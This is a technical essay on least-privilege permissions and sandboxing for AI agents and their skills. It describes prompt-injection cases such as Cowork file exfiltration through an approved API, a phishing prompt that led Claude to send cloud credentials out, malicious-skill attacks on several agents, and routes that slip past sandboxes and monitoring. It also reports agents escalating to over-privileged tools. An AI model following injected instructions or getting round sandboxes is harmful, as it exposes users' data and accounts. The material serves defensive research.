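The table also assumes that someone can grant the five permissions separately, but an unrestricted shell provides most of them. It can read a file with `cat`, write one by redirecting output, and reach the network with `curl`. If the publishing token is in a file or an environment variable, the shell can use that too. Suppose the programmer takes the network and the token off the agent's list before asking it to fix a test, but leaves it a shell under their own account. On paper, the agent now has no excess permissions, but it can still do all five things. Granting the permissions separately restricts the agent only if a sandbox limits what the shell can reach.

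Database tools can have the same problem. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes an official MCP server for the Snowflake data service with a tool called `execute_sql`, which accepts any query. The paper recommends narrower tools, such as one that takes a month and a year, runs a query that the data team has reviewed, and returns the revenue. Permission to use that tool defines fairly precisely what the agent can do, but someone has to build a tool for each kind of question.

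### Many possible programs and no developer

The formula requires *R*(*t*) to be known. A reviewer can estimate it from a conventional program's code, much as Stowaway did for Android apps. Errico and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for an agent, because the sequence of tools it will use depends on the request and on the data it encounters along the way. They consider this flexibility a feature, since people want an agent to try something else when a tool returns an error. Christodorescu and colleagues write that there is "no fixed program to analyze", because the agent in effect writes many programs while it works.

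One response is to have the model write code for the whole task before it reads any outside data, as in the research design CaMeL, so that ordinary code analysis can check the plan. This suits tasks that go as expected. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper mostly from Nvidia, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that a missing dependency or a retired interface is enough to break a fixed plan. They give the example of debugging, where nobody can list the files in advance because most of the job is finding out which files and logs matter.

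Even for a simple task, it may be impossible to list the permissions an agent needs until the user has typed the request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of telling a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else on GitLab. No developer could have shipped this policy with the agent, because it names an issue that only the user had in mind.

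The user then asks the same agent to summarise issue 745. The agent still needs to read the issue but should no longer be able to comment. The runtime could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to revise the permissions while the context contains text from the issue. Strangers may have written that text, and it could influence the revision.

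Some requests don't determine the minimum permissions an agent needs. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, the messages the agent needs depend on what that user considers urgent. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would sometimes have to ask the user. They describe a similar difficulty for a coding agent that reads an instruction to install a package. The package may look relevant but be malicious, and people also install such packages when they follow troubleshooting advice from the web.

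### Needs that change during the task

According to *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent's permission policy has to adapt to both the task and what the agent has found out so far. A policy broad enough for every task blocks few attacks, while one written for a single task is too narrow for the next.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week". At first, the agent only needs to search for an email with that sender and subject. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now also needs tools to read email, look up Slack details and post to Slack. Once the lookup returns the user's Slack name, the agent needs permission to post only to that name. The required permissions grow and then shrink within a few steps.

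In the notation above, *R*(*t*) should be *R*(*t*, *h*), where *h* is everything the agent has seen so far. This makes security harder, because *h* includes text from other people. In the same example, one recent message contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Alice's email and the attacker's both reach the agent as tool output, and acting on either requires a tool that the user didn't mention in the original request. Refusing every such expansion of permissions would block both the attack and the job the user asked for.

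Progent narrows a policy automatically but requires approval to widen it. If the user is the approver, approval can become a formality. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that prompts are a weak way to catch attacks, but it doesn't show that users approve attacks, since many of the requests were probably legitimate.

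It is unclear how often an agent's needs change during a task in ordinary use. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test set for defences against prompt injection, require a new plan or policy partway through. They see this as a defect that makes rigid defences look more useful than they are, but it could equally mean that such tasks are rare in practice. The ratio is poor evidence for either view, because AgentDojo's makers built it to test attacks and defences and didn't sample what people ask of agents.

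### Calls without a purpose, credentials without a task

Even someone who knew the right permissions would still have to express them in terms that a machine can enforce. The kernel is the best place to catch every file access, but a system call carries little information about its purpose. When `extract.py` opens an invoice to summarise it, the kernel receives the same `read` request as when a malicious script opens the invoice to steal it. Likewise, a sandbox rule that allows connections to GitHub allows both downloading a library and uploading the invoice to a stranger's repository.

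Christodorescu and colleagues connect this to what security researchers call the semantic gap. It is widest for agents that operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, because a rule about where an agent may click becomes useless once the page changes. ceLLMate, a sandbox for such agents, instead checks the HTTP messages that the browser sends to a website, where posting a comment and deleting an issue are different requests. This works only for sites whose developers describe what their requests do.

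Services also issue credentials that cover much more than one task. Errico and colleagues found that GitHub's official MCP server offered over 90 tools, including ones that delete files and workflow logs. They add that nearly all programs that connect to MCP servers pick up new tools automatically. If a remote server gained a tool for deleting repositories, agents would have it without anyone approving the change, so *G* can grow between sessions.

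Parkinson and colleagues examine the August 2026 release of the same server. Signing in with GitHub's older type of access token, with its general repository scope, gives the agent about 40 usable tools. Sixteen of them can write, and all of them work on every repository the user can reach. The count is lower than 90 partly because it covers only what this token allows. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools on that repository.

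Attackers can exploit permissions that an agent has but doesn't need for its current task. In May 2025, security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token with read access to only the public repository would have stopped the attack, and GitHub offers such tokens. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. The user would need a new token each time, so a broad token is much more convenient.

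Overly broad credentials are also common where no agent is involved. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, which found that 99.8% were over-privileged. A workflow is a fixed script, so its author could in principle have listed the permissions it needs. Many of agents' excess permissions probably come from the same preference for convenience and would remain even if *R*(*t*) were known. This counts against the claim that agents are a special case. However, a workflow's owner can trim its permissions once, while the permissions an agent needs may change with the next request.

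### When agents choose the stronger tool

An agent can start using an unneeded permission on its own, whereas in a fixed script such a permission normally goes unused unless an attacker gains access to it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents use more powerful tools than they need, in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three more powerful, any of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A narrow tool does it through the personnel system, which notifies people and keeps an audit log, while a powerful one writes directly to the employee database. The agent's choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three narrow ones. The agent has five turns, and the first call to each narrow tool returns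 a temporary error, such as a failed connection.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of the scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 each stayed under 10%.

Most choices of a powerful tool followed an error. GPT-5.2 picked one in 5 scenarios straight away, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

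Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one model, it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 22% to 86%, but over-privileged choices also rose, from 50% to 61%. This can happen because a request such as changing an employee's manager is legitimate, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. The large models ranked in the same order as before, but some rates were very different. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, partly because the model tended to call tools that didn't exist after an error. DeepSeek-v3.2's fell from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 33.3% to 38.4%. The two teams' set-ups differed in details such as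 the order of the tools, so a single model's percentage is unreliable on its own.

When every tool worked the first time in the rerun, the two Qwen3 models that had made over-privileged choices in 57% and 63% of scenarios used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6%. The high rates therefore reflect how models react to failure, in a benchmark where every narrow tool fails once. Ordinary services fail much less often, and many don't offer three more powerful substitutes.

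In another respect, the benchmark is too lenient. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried all three narrow ones, even though any of those would have worked on a second attempt. Counting those cases, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool in 87% of scenarios, up from the official 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 8%, but it completed just a fifth of the tasks, because it usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A user might well prefer an error report to a direct edit of the employee database.

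Parkinson and colleagues did the rerun mainly to see whether labels help. They added each tool's privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools before using the same powerful one. When also told to prefer the least privilege and to retry, it called the first narrow tool again and succeeded.

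Across all the scenarios, the labels and the instruction together raised the share of tasks that this model completed without a powerful tool from 19% to 51%. That was the best result with both measures among models that had often escalated, but the researchers acknowledge that much still depends on enforcement. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels, so the results may not describe current models.

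### Computing permissions from the request

A runtime could avoid some of these choices by withholding powerful tools from tasks that don't need them. This is easier for agents than for human staff. Companies usually assign permissions by role, because changing an accountant's access for every task would take up other people's time. An agent's task already arrives as text, so a program can read it and issue matching permissions before work begins. Some of the credentials needed for this already exist, such as the tokens GitHub can issue to apps, which expire after an hour and work only on named repositories.

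Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested limiting an agent's permissions to those its task needs, using an invented company with six departments. Each of the 600 written tasks is labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan weights each permission at 1, 2 or 3 points by risk, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. A role ceiling limits the agent to the permissions its department may use. A task classifier, which is a small language model, reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs.

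On 100 test tasks, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The classifier has 355 million parameters and took about fourteen minutes to train on one graphics processor, yet it was about as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model. It reads only the request, so it doesn't have to become more capable as the agents do. A third mechanism, rules against risky combinations of permissions, removed no more exposure in normal operation.

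The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier on its own left an average of 4.9 points per task, about 0.5 of them unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.4 points on average, and even perfect scoping could have removed only about 86% of the exposure. Noyan's system gets close to 86% partly by withholding permissions it should have granted.

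With the classifier alone, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Before running the tests, Noyan had decided that a system fit for deployment should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types) of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. Someone who uses an agent all day would be missing a needed permission in about one of every five tasks, and might soon turn the system off.

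Noyan worked alone, used synthetic data, and trained the classifier on the same six departments that appeared in the test. An attacker who could alter the text of a request could probably get the classifier to grant too many permissions, as Noyan accepts, but the evaluation doesn't measure how easily, because all the requests were harmless. The baseline also makes the system look better, since it gives every agent all 15 permissions. The classifier removed 78% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling.

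Even so, the result shows that a request often contains enough information to rule out most permissions, so the lack of a developer who knows the task matters less than the argument about design suggests. The result applies much less to tasks whose needs emerge later. For example, a classifier that reads "carry out the actions in Alice's email" cannot predict that the agent will need Slack.

It also can't divide permissions more finely than the service does. In Noyan's tests, the single permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that remained, because it covered harmless and sensitive records alike. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

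### Do narrow skills escape the problem?

A skill with one job is much more like a conventional program than a general agent is. The PDF skill's author knows that extract.py reads one PDF and writes one text file. The script is fixed code, so its author could list its permissions and a reviewer could check them. In principle, the minimum permissions for bundled scripts like this should not be hard to state.

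The skill's instructions are less predictable, though the author has some control over that too. The instruction "Install a text-recognition program" requires network access and the ability to run whatever the agent downloads. If the author instead bundled a particular program and told the agent to run it, the skill would need neither. A skill's minimum permissions depend partly on how it is written, so an author could write a skill to work in a tight sandbox. Authors have less room to do this with skills for debugging or open-ended research.

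Skill authors often don't take the trouble to limit permissions to what a skill needs, according to Lakera, which sells AI security products. It collected 4,310 OpenClaw skills and examined 221 in depth. Of those, 70.1% requested broader OAuth access than they required, such as full access to a repository when read access would have been enough. (OAuth is a standard way for users to let a program act on their account with another service.) Lakera doesn't explain how it chose the 221 skills or decided what each one required, and it has a commercial interest in finding problems, so the percentage is only a rough sign that over-broad requests are common.

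If it is even roughly right, many skills request more permissions than they need, for reasons that have little to do with the unpredictability of agents. Lakera calls the flaws it found "architectural choices" and says that they are not inherent to AI systems. That description fits the skills whose authors could have requested read-only access better than it fits the GitLab and Slack examples, where the minimum permissions depended on a user's request or on an email that no author had seen.

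Even a well-written skill's narrow purpose does little to limit what it can reach while all of an agent's skills share the same permissions. For example, extract.py could still read a publishing token that only a release skill needs.

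## What a sandbox breaks for an agent and what it leaves exposed

A sandbox can keep a publishing token away from extract.py by leaving it out of the script's environment. It may also leave out the invoice and the PDF library. The user then has to put some of these back, and whatever they add for one skill is usually available to everything else in the sandbox.

### The PDF skill in OpenClaw's sandbox

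When OpenClaw's sandbox is on, it runs tools in a container either for every session (`all` mode) or for every session except the agent's main one (`non-main` mode). In `non-main` mode, the main session's tools run directly on the user's machine. OpenClaw's shortest example configuration uses `non-main`, so someone who copies it and asks for an invoice total in the main session gets no isolation.

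Suppose the user chooses `all`, leaves the other settings alone and asks for the total on an invoice in their Documents folder. The agent can't find the file because its tools can access only a separate workspace. OpenClaw copies the skills into that workspace, but not the user's documents. If the user attaches the invoice to a message, OpenClaw copies it there too, and the agent can start the task.

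Step 1 of the skill runs `python scripts/extract.py`. OpenClaw builds its default image on Debian Linux, where the Python command is `python3`, so the first attempt fails and the model has to work out the right command. If extract.py relies on a PDF library, the second attempt also fails, because the image contains little beyond a shell, Python, Git and a few text and download utilities.

If the invoice is a scan, the agent is supposed to install a text-recognition program in step 2. Three settings prevent this: the container has no network connection, its root file system is read-only, and commands run under an ordinary account instead of the administrator account (root) needed to install packages. A user who enables only the network connection will get a different error on the next attempt.

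Step 4 fails without raising an error. The agent was told to save the result next to the original file, but it is working from a copy in the sandbox, so it saves the result there and nothing new appears in the Documents folder.

Other skills can fail because the sandbox lacks something else they need. A skill with JavaScript scripts usually needs Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the default image doesn't include it. A skill that calls an online service often reads an API key from an environment variable, but sandboxed commands don't inherit those variables from the user's machine.

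OpenClaw offers a repair for each of these failures:

| What fails | Repair | What else the repair allows |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a program | Network access, a writable file system and the root account | Any code in the container can send out whatever it can read |
| Installing a program | A custom image with the program already in it | Little beyond what the program itself does |
| Running JavaScript | OpenClaw's larger image, which includes Node | More tools for hostile code, but no new data or connections |
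| Opening the invoice | Mounting its folder in the container | Any code in the container can read the whole folder, and change it if the mount is writable |
| Calling an online service | Passing the API key as an environment variable | Any command in the container can read the key, as can anyone with access to Docker on the machine |
| A command that can't work in the container | Marking it as elevated | The command runs outside the sandbox |

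It is hard to grant network access only for the time it takes to install a program. OpenClaw can run a set-up command once, just after it creates a container, but the network setting applies for as long as the container exists. To close the network through OpenClaw's settings, the user has to recreate the container. That deletes the installed program and runs the set-up command again, which now fails because the new container has no network access.

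An API key has a similar drawback. It is useless without a connection to the service, so the user has to grant both, which gives a malicious skill something to steal and a way to send it out.

OpenClaw is stricter about mounted folders. By default, it refuses to mount anything outside the agent's workspace, and it blocks folders that usually hold credentials, such as the one for SSH keys. To share a folder of invoices from outside the workspace, the user has to turn on a setting named `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources`. The name suggests a risk as large as sharing the whole disk, so it may discourage users from sharing a fairly harmless folder.

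For the PDF skill, the safest repairs are good enough. Someone can build an image containing the PDF library and a text-recognition program, and the user can attach invoices to messages. The skill then works without network access or access to the user's folders. But someone has to prepare that image, and another when the next skill needs something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

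### Exceptions in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox breaks much less. The PDF skill can use the Python and the libraries already on the user's machine and read the invoice where it is. But extract.py can also read most of the disk, and it inherits the session's environment variables, including any credentials in them. A setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from that environment, but the user has to turn it on.

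Users choose between two sandbox modes. In regular mode, Claude Code still asks for permission to run commands as it would without a sandbox, so the sandbox adds a second layer of protection but doesn't reduce interruptions. In auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, so they can change project files even in a session where Claude Code's own editing tool would have to ask first.

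Installing the text-recognition program would probably fail at first here too, because commands in the sandbox can write only to the current folder. The user can allow writing to another folder or approve a retry outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends allowing another folder when that is enough, but warns against allowing folders that hold programs or shell settings, because code in the sandbox could put a program there that the user later runs with full access.

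Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. On a Mac, `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, which manage GitHub accounts and cloud servers, may fail to verify the sites they connect to. Anthropic advises listing these tools as excluded commands, which run outside the sandbox.

The commands excluded from the sandbox are among the most powerful a programmer has. A misled agent can use `terraform` to delete a company's servers, or Docker to gain control of the user's whole machine. Claude Code's permission rules still apply to these commands, so their safety depends on those rules and on the user's attention.

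### Why people don't use sandboxes

Prasakis asked 80 people about sandboxes before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on the Mac, and published the results in October 2026. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 used to, and 35 never had.

The 33 current and former users could choose several difficulties from a list:

| Difficulty | Respondents |
|---|---|
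| Setting up tools, logins and shell settings from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports, local servers and other networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A mismatch of operating systems, such as a Linux sandbox on a Mac | 3 |
| Usual tools not working | 2 |

The top three problems are the same ones the PDF skill had in OpenClaw's container. Each affected less than a quarter of the group, and 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

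Friction does much less to explain why 35 people had never used a sandbox. Of these, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and nine thought it wasn't worth the effort for what they did. Only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult.

Seven of the 35 also said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, although they reported never having used a sandbox. Some may have had one running and not counted it. Others may have been unprotected without knowing it, since 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

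Prasakis treats the results as informal signals that don't generalise. The respondents came from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects real use of sandboxes to be well below 38.2%. The groups are also so small that one or two different answers would reorder the list of difficulties.

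SideKernel's design gives up some isolation to avoid the top complaints in the survey. It mounts the current folder automatically, as a programmer would expect, so the agent could destroy anything in it. It also makes any network port that opens inside the sandbox available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a hostile service there.

### Fewer prompts, or prompts that people read

The usual alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before each risky action, but approval fatigue makes this less reliable. Claude Code originally let an agent read files but asked the user before it wrote files, ran shell commands or accessed the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users grew careless with these prompts within weeks. Anthropic first responded by adding a sandbox, which it reports cut the number of prompts by 84%.

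Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure and Anthropic's measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good. Both come from companies promoting the feature, and neither measures attacks prevented. Cursor explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that it chose a sandbox without network access over very detailed lists of allowed commands because it wanted users to have fewer decisions to make.

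Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that people approve by habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. They evidently read some dialogs closely, although many of those rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than safety.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

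The testers were not working on their own computers or code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with real files to lose, and the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue because the setting was artificial throughout, though tired people on a paid task may hurry more than others. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that the results supported.

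Many users have turned off most permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Unless these users have also turned on the sandbox, almost nothing prevents a skill's script from accessing their accounts.

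If a session would have produced 50 prompts without a sandbox, an 84% cut leaves 8, which might keep the user as attentive as Anthropic's testers were at the start of a session. But those testers still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Sandboxing can spare users many pointless prompts, but the remaining ones would still be a poor defence.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing the prompts with auto mode by default on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode works independently of the sandbox and doesn't limit what an approved command can reach. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

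### What code can still do inside a working sandbox

The simplest remaining harm is to the files that the sandbox shares. Docker Sandboxes keeps an agent away from the rest of the disk but lets it read, change and delete anything in the project folder, including build scripts and Git hooks. A Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a programmer records a change. A malicious skill could write a hook from inside the virtual machine without exploiting any flaw in it. The next time the programmer records a change from a terminal outside the virtual machine, Git would run the hook with the programmer's full access.

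Zed, another code editor with an agent, closes this route by blocking its sandboxed tools from writing to a project's .git folder. It can't block writes to every file the programmer will later run, because an agent asked to fix a failing test has to be able to edit the test, the program under test, or both.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock offers a different protection, which can hold back a command's file changes until somebody accepts or discards them. A user can then easily undo a mass deletion, but will catch a subtle change only by reading closely. Users may well approve a long list of edits without checking each one, as they do with a long series of prompts.

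A script can do harm using only the permissions it needs. For example, extract.py has to write the text of an invoice to a file. A malicious version could replace the supplier's bank account number in that text with the attacker's. Every sandbox described here would allow this, because the script needs permission to write the file.

Data can also leave through services that the sandbox permits. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function. In the reported attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's file service to the attacker's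 account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there, so it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts API requests only if they carry that machine's own token. Even very strict settings elsewhere carry the same risk. SideKernel, for example, can block all outside traffic except to this API address, but the attack on Cowork went through that address. Stopping such an attack requires checking whose key each request carries.

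Larger sites such as GitHub offer more such routes. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name a program gives and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved site and reach another one behind it. Sandlock can apply rules to individual web requests, such as permitting downloads from a site but not uploads. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the confined program trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock read its connections.

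Keeping credentials out of the sandbox gives only partial protection. Docker Sandboxes holds them on the host and adds them to outgoing requests, so a skill can't read a key and send it to someone. But code in the sandbox can make requests that carry the key while the session lasts. A skill could use the user's GitHub token to delete a repository, for example, if the token's permissions and the network rules allowed it.

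A sandbox doesn't stop text from steering the model. An instruction hidden in an invoice still reaches the model and can make it misreport a total or delete the other invoices in the folder. Wang and Zheng accept that confining a single process can't solve this, because a legitimate step often needs private data, outside content and a network connection at once.

A sandbox can still limit the damage when an agent follows a malicious prompt. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested a colleague with a phishing email that asked for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a check for suspicious instructions had few signs of an attack to detect. A sandbox that hid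 the credentials file or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

All this assumes that the sandbox holds, and capable agents have escaped from sandboxes in tests, as Prasakis notes.

### Confining a tool, a skill, a session or the whole agent

The damage a misled agent can do inside a sandbox also depends on how much the sandbox contains. IronClaw confines each tool separately when the agent calls it directly, so a weather tool can't open a connection that only the mail tool needs. Sandlock similarly applies a separate policy to each command or to each stage in a chain of commands.

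The advantage is clearest when the steps of a job need different permissions. Installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests usually doesn't. With Sandlock, the runtime can give the two commands different permissions, or withdraw network access when the tests start. In a chain of commands, it can also deny network access to the stage that reads untrusted text. But someone has to write these policies, or a program has to work them out.

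Confining each tool separately doesn't stop one tool's output from affecting how the model uses another. Even IronClaw puts all tool results into one shared context, so text from a malicious invoice can leave a tightly confined PDF tool as ordinary output and influence what the model does with the mail tool.

Confining each skill separately seems to suit a marketplace of skills, but it is much harder for instructions than for bundled scripts. A runtime can tell that extract.py belongs to the PDF skill, so it can feasibly confine that script. But once the model has loaded the PDF skill and a mail skill, both sets of instructions are in the conversation, and a command it then writes may follow from either or both. The runtime has no reliable way to decide which skill's permissions apply. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context that contains only what it needs, but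 none of the four agents they tested did so.

OpenClaw can create one container per session instead of one per agent. This keeps files the agent handled in a group chat out of its user's other conversations. All skills in a session still share the container, along with any network access and keys the user has added.

NemoClaw puts the whole agent in one container, so the boundary covers everything the agent runs, including tools that nobody thought to confine individually. An outer boundary can also remove a weakness in Claude Code's design, where a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it. An injected instruction or a tired user can lead that process to exempt a command. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exemption.

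Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Before that, the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code. It moved local MCP servers out too, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

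Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, using the recommended default settings where possible. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | None by default | Each directly called tool | The whole agent |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| Attacks blocked | 0 | 5 | 5 |
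| Attacks that didn't apply | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Success of the five attacks through a skill | All five | None (one blocked, four didn't apply) | All five |

IronClaw's total is better partly because it has fewer features, which left four of the attacks with nothing to target. It is also a separate program written with security in mind, so the results don't show how much confining individual tools contributed.

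NemoClaw is more informative because it runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls. The container stopped attackers from overwriting the agent's program, changing its configuration, listing environment variables, collecting credentials and fetching arbitrary web pages. These are all attacks on the host or the network.

All five attacks delivered through a malicious skill still worked. The skill could cause injected commands to run, download and start a second program, read another skill's private log, write to the agent's memory and evade the security audit. NemoClaw protects the computer from the agent but does little to protect the agent from its skills or the skills from one another.

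Two attacks succeeded against all four agents in the study, including Nanobot, which is not in the table. One read data from another user's session, and the other made the agent send messages to strangers through its own chat account. A network filter can hardly prevent the second attack, because it can detect only a connection to the chat service, which the agent needs to reach.

An outer sandbox could protect the computer while smaller ones inside it separate the tools, but nesting them is awkward in practice. In an ordinary container, Claude Code's Linux sandbox can't start unless the user selects a weaker version, which lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes. Anthropic advises using the weaker version only where the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

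## Permission systems for skills and tasks, and their test results

Researchers have proposed several systems for deciding which limits a sandbox should enforce. They differ mainly in what they attach permissions to. AgentBound attaches them to an MCP server, SkillGuard to a skill, and SkillScope, Progent and IntentCap to the task the user has requested. A developer can write a server's permissions once, before release, but a task's permissions depend on the user's request, so a model usually writes them after the request arrives.

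### Permissions for a server

An MCP server is a conventional program, so a fixed manifest suits it about as well as it suits a phone app. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) models its manifest on Android's. The developer ships the server with a JSON file that describes what the server is for and lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files, running commands or making outgoing connections.

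If somebody rebuilt the PDF skill as an MCP server, its manifest would list `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`. When the agent starts the server, AgentBound prompts the user to turn these into specific permissions, such as reading the invoices folder and writing one text file. The folder can differ between runs, but the user must approve each change. If the agent requests a kind of access not in the manifest, such as a network connection, AgentBound aborts the run.

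AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that starts with no access. It mounts the approved folders, passes in the approved environment variables and sets a firewall to allow only the approved addresses. It installs the server's packages before it restricts network access, a sequence that is hard to arrange in OpenClaw's sandbox. The server's code doesn't need to change.

Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had models write the manifests. One model read a server's source code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a stronger model merged these into one. They then posted the merged manifests for 96 popular servers on the projects' GitHub pages and asked the developers to check them. About three-quarters of the developers never answered, and the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections.

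A more informative test compared the generated manifests with hand-written ones. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers, deciding on 17 capabilities for each. The generated manifests matched 96.5% of these 816 decisions, and 28 of the 48 were identical to the hand-written ones. Many of the decisions were easy, though, since few servers use a camera or a Bluetooth connection. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had left out a capability. With enforcement on, such an omission blocks the server from doing something it needs to do, so somebody is likely to notice and fix it.

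The general capabilities narrow a server's access only slightly. According to the generated manifests for 296 popular servers, 83% needed to make outgoing connections, 80% to use environment variables and 74% to read files. Most of the protection therefore comes from the specific folders and addresses the user approves.

Bühler and colleagues also tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight and some in a ninth. One server, which was presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps, secretly switched to a different internet address, and the firewall blocked the connection. AgentBound couldn't stop a clock server whose tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through another tool that had permission to make them. The container added a few hundred milliseconds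 at start-up and less than a millisecond per operation. The researchers didn't measure whether agents completed fewer ordinary tasks.

### Permissions for a skill

AgentBound doesn't cover a skill's instructions or commands that the agent runs in its own shell. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, attach the manifest to the skill instead. The skill's author writes it, and a simplified version for the PDF skill could look like this:

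```json
{
  "permissions": [
    {"capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
     "constraints": {"workspace_only": true}},
    {"capability": "file.write", "effect": "allow",
     "constraints": {"workspace_only": true}},
    {"capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "allow"},
    {"capability": "package.install", "effect": "confirm"}
  ]
}
```

When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to the session's policy, which also contains default rules and any approvals the user has given. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a capability and looks it up in the policy. If the entry is marked "confirm", the user can allow the action once or for the rest of the session, or refuse it. An approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so it can't give access to other folders.

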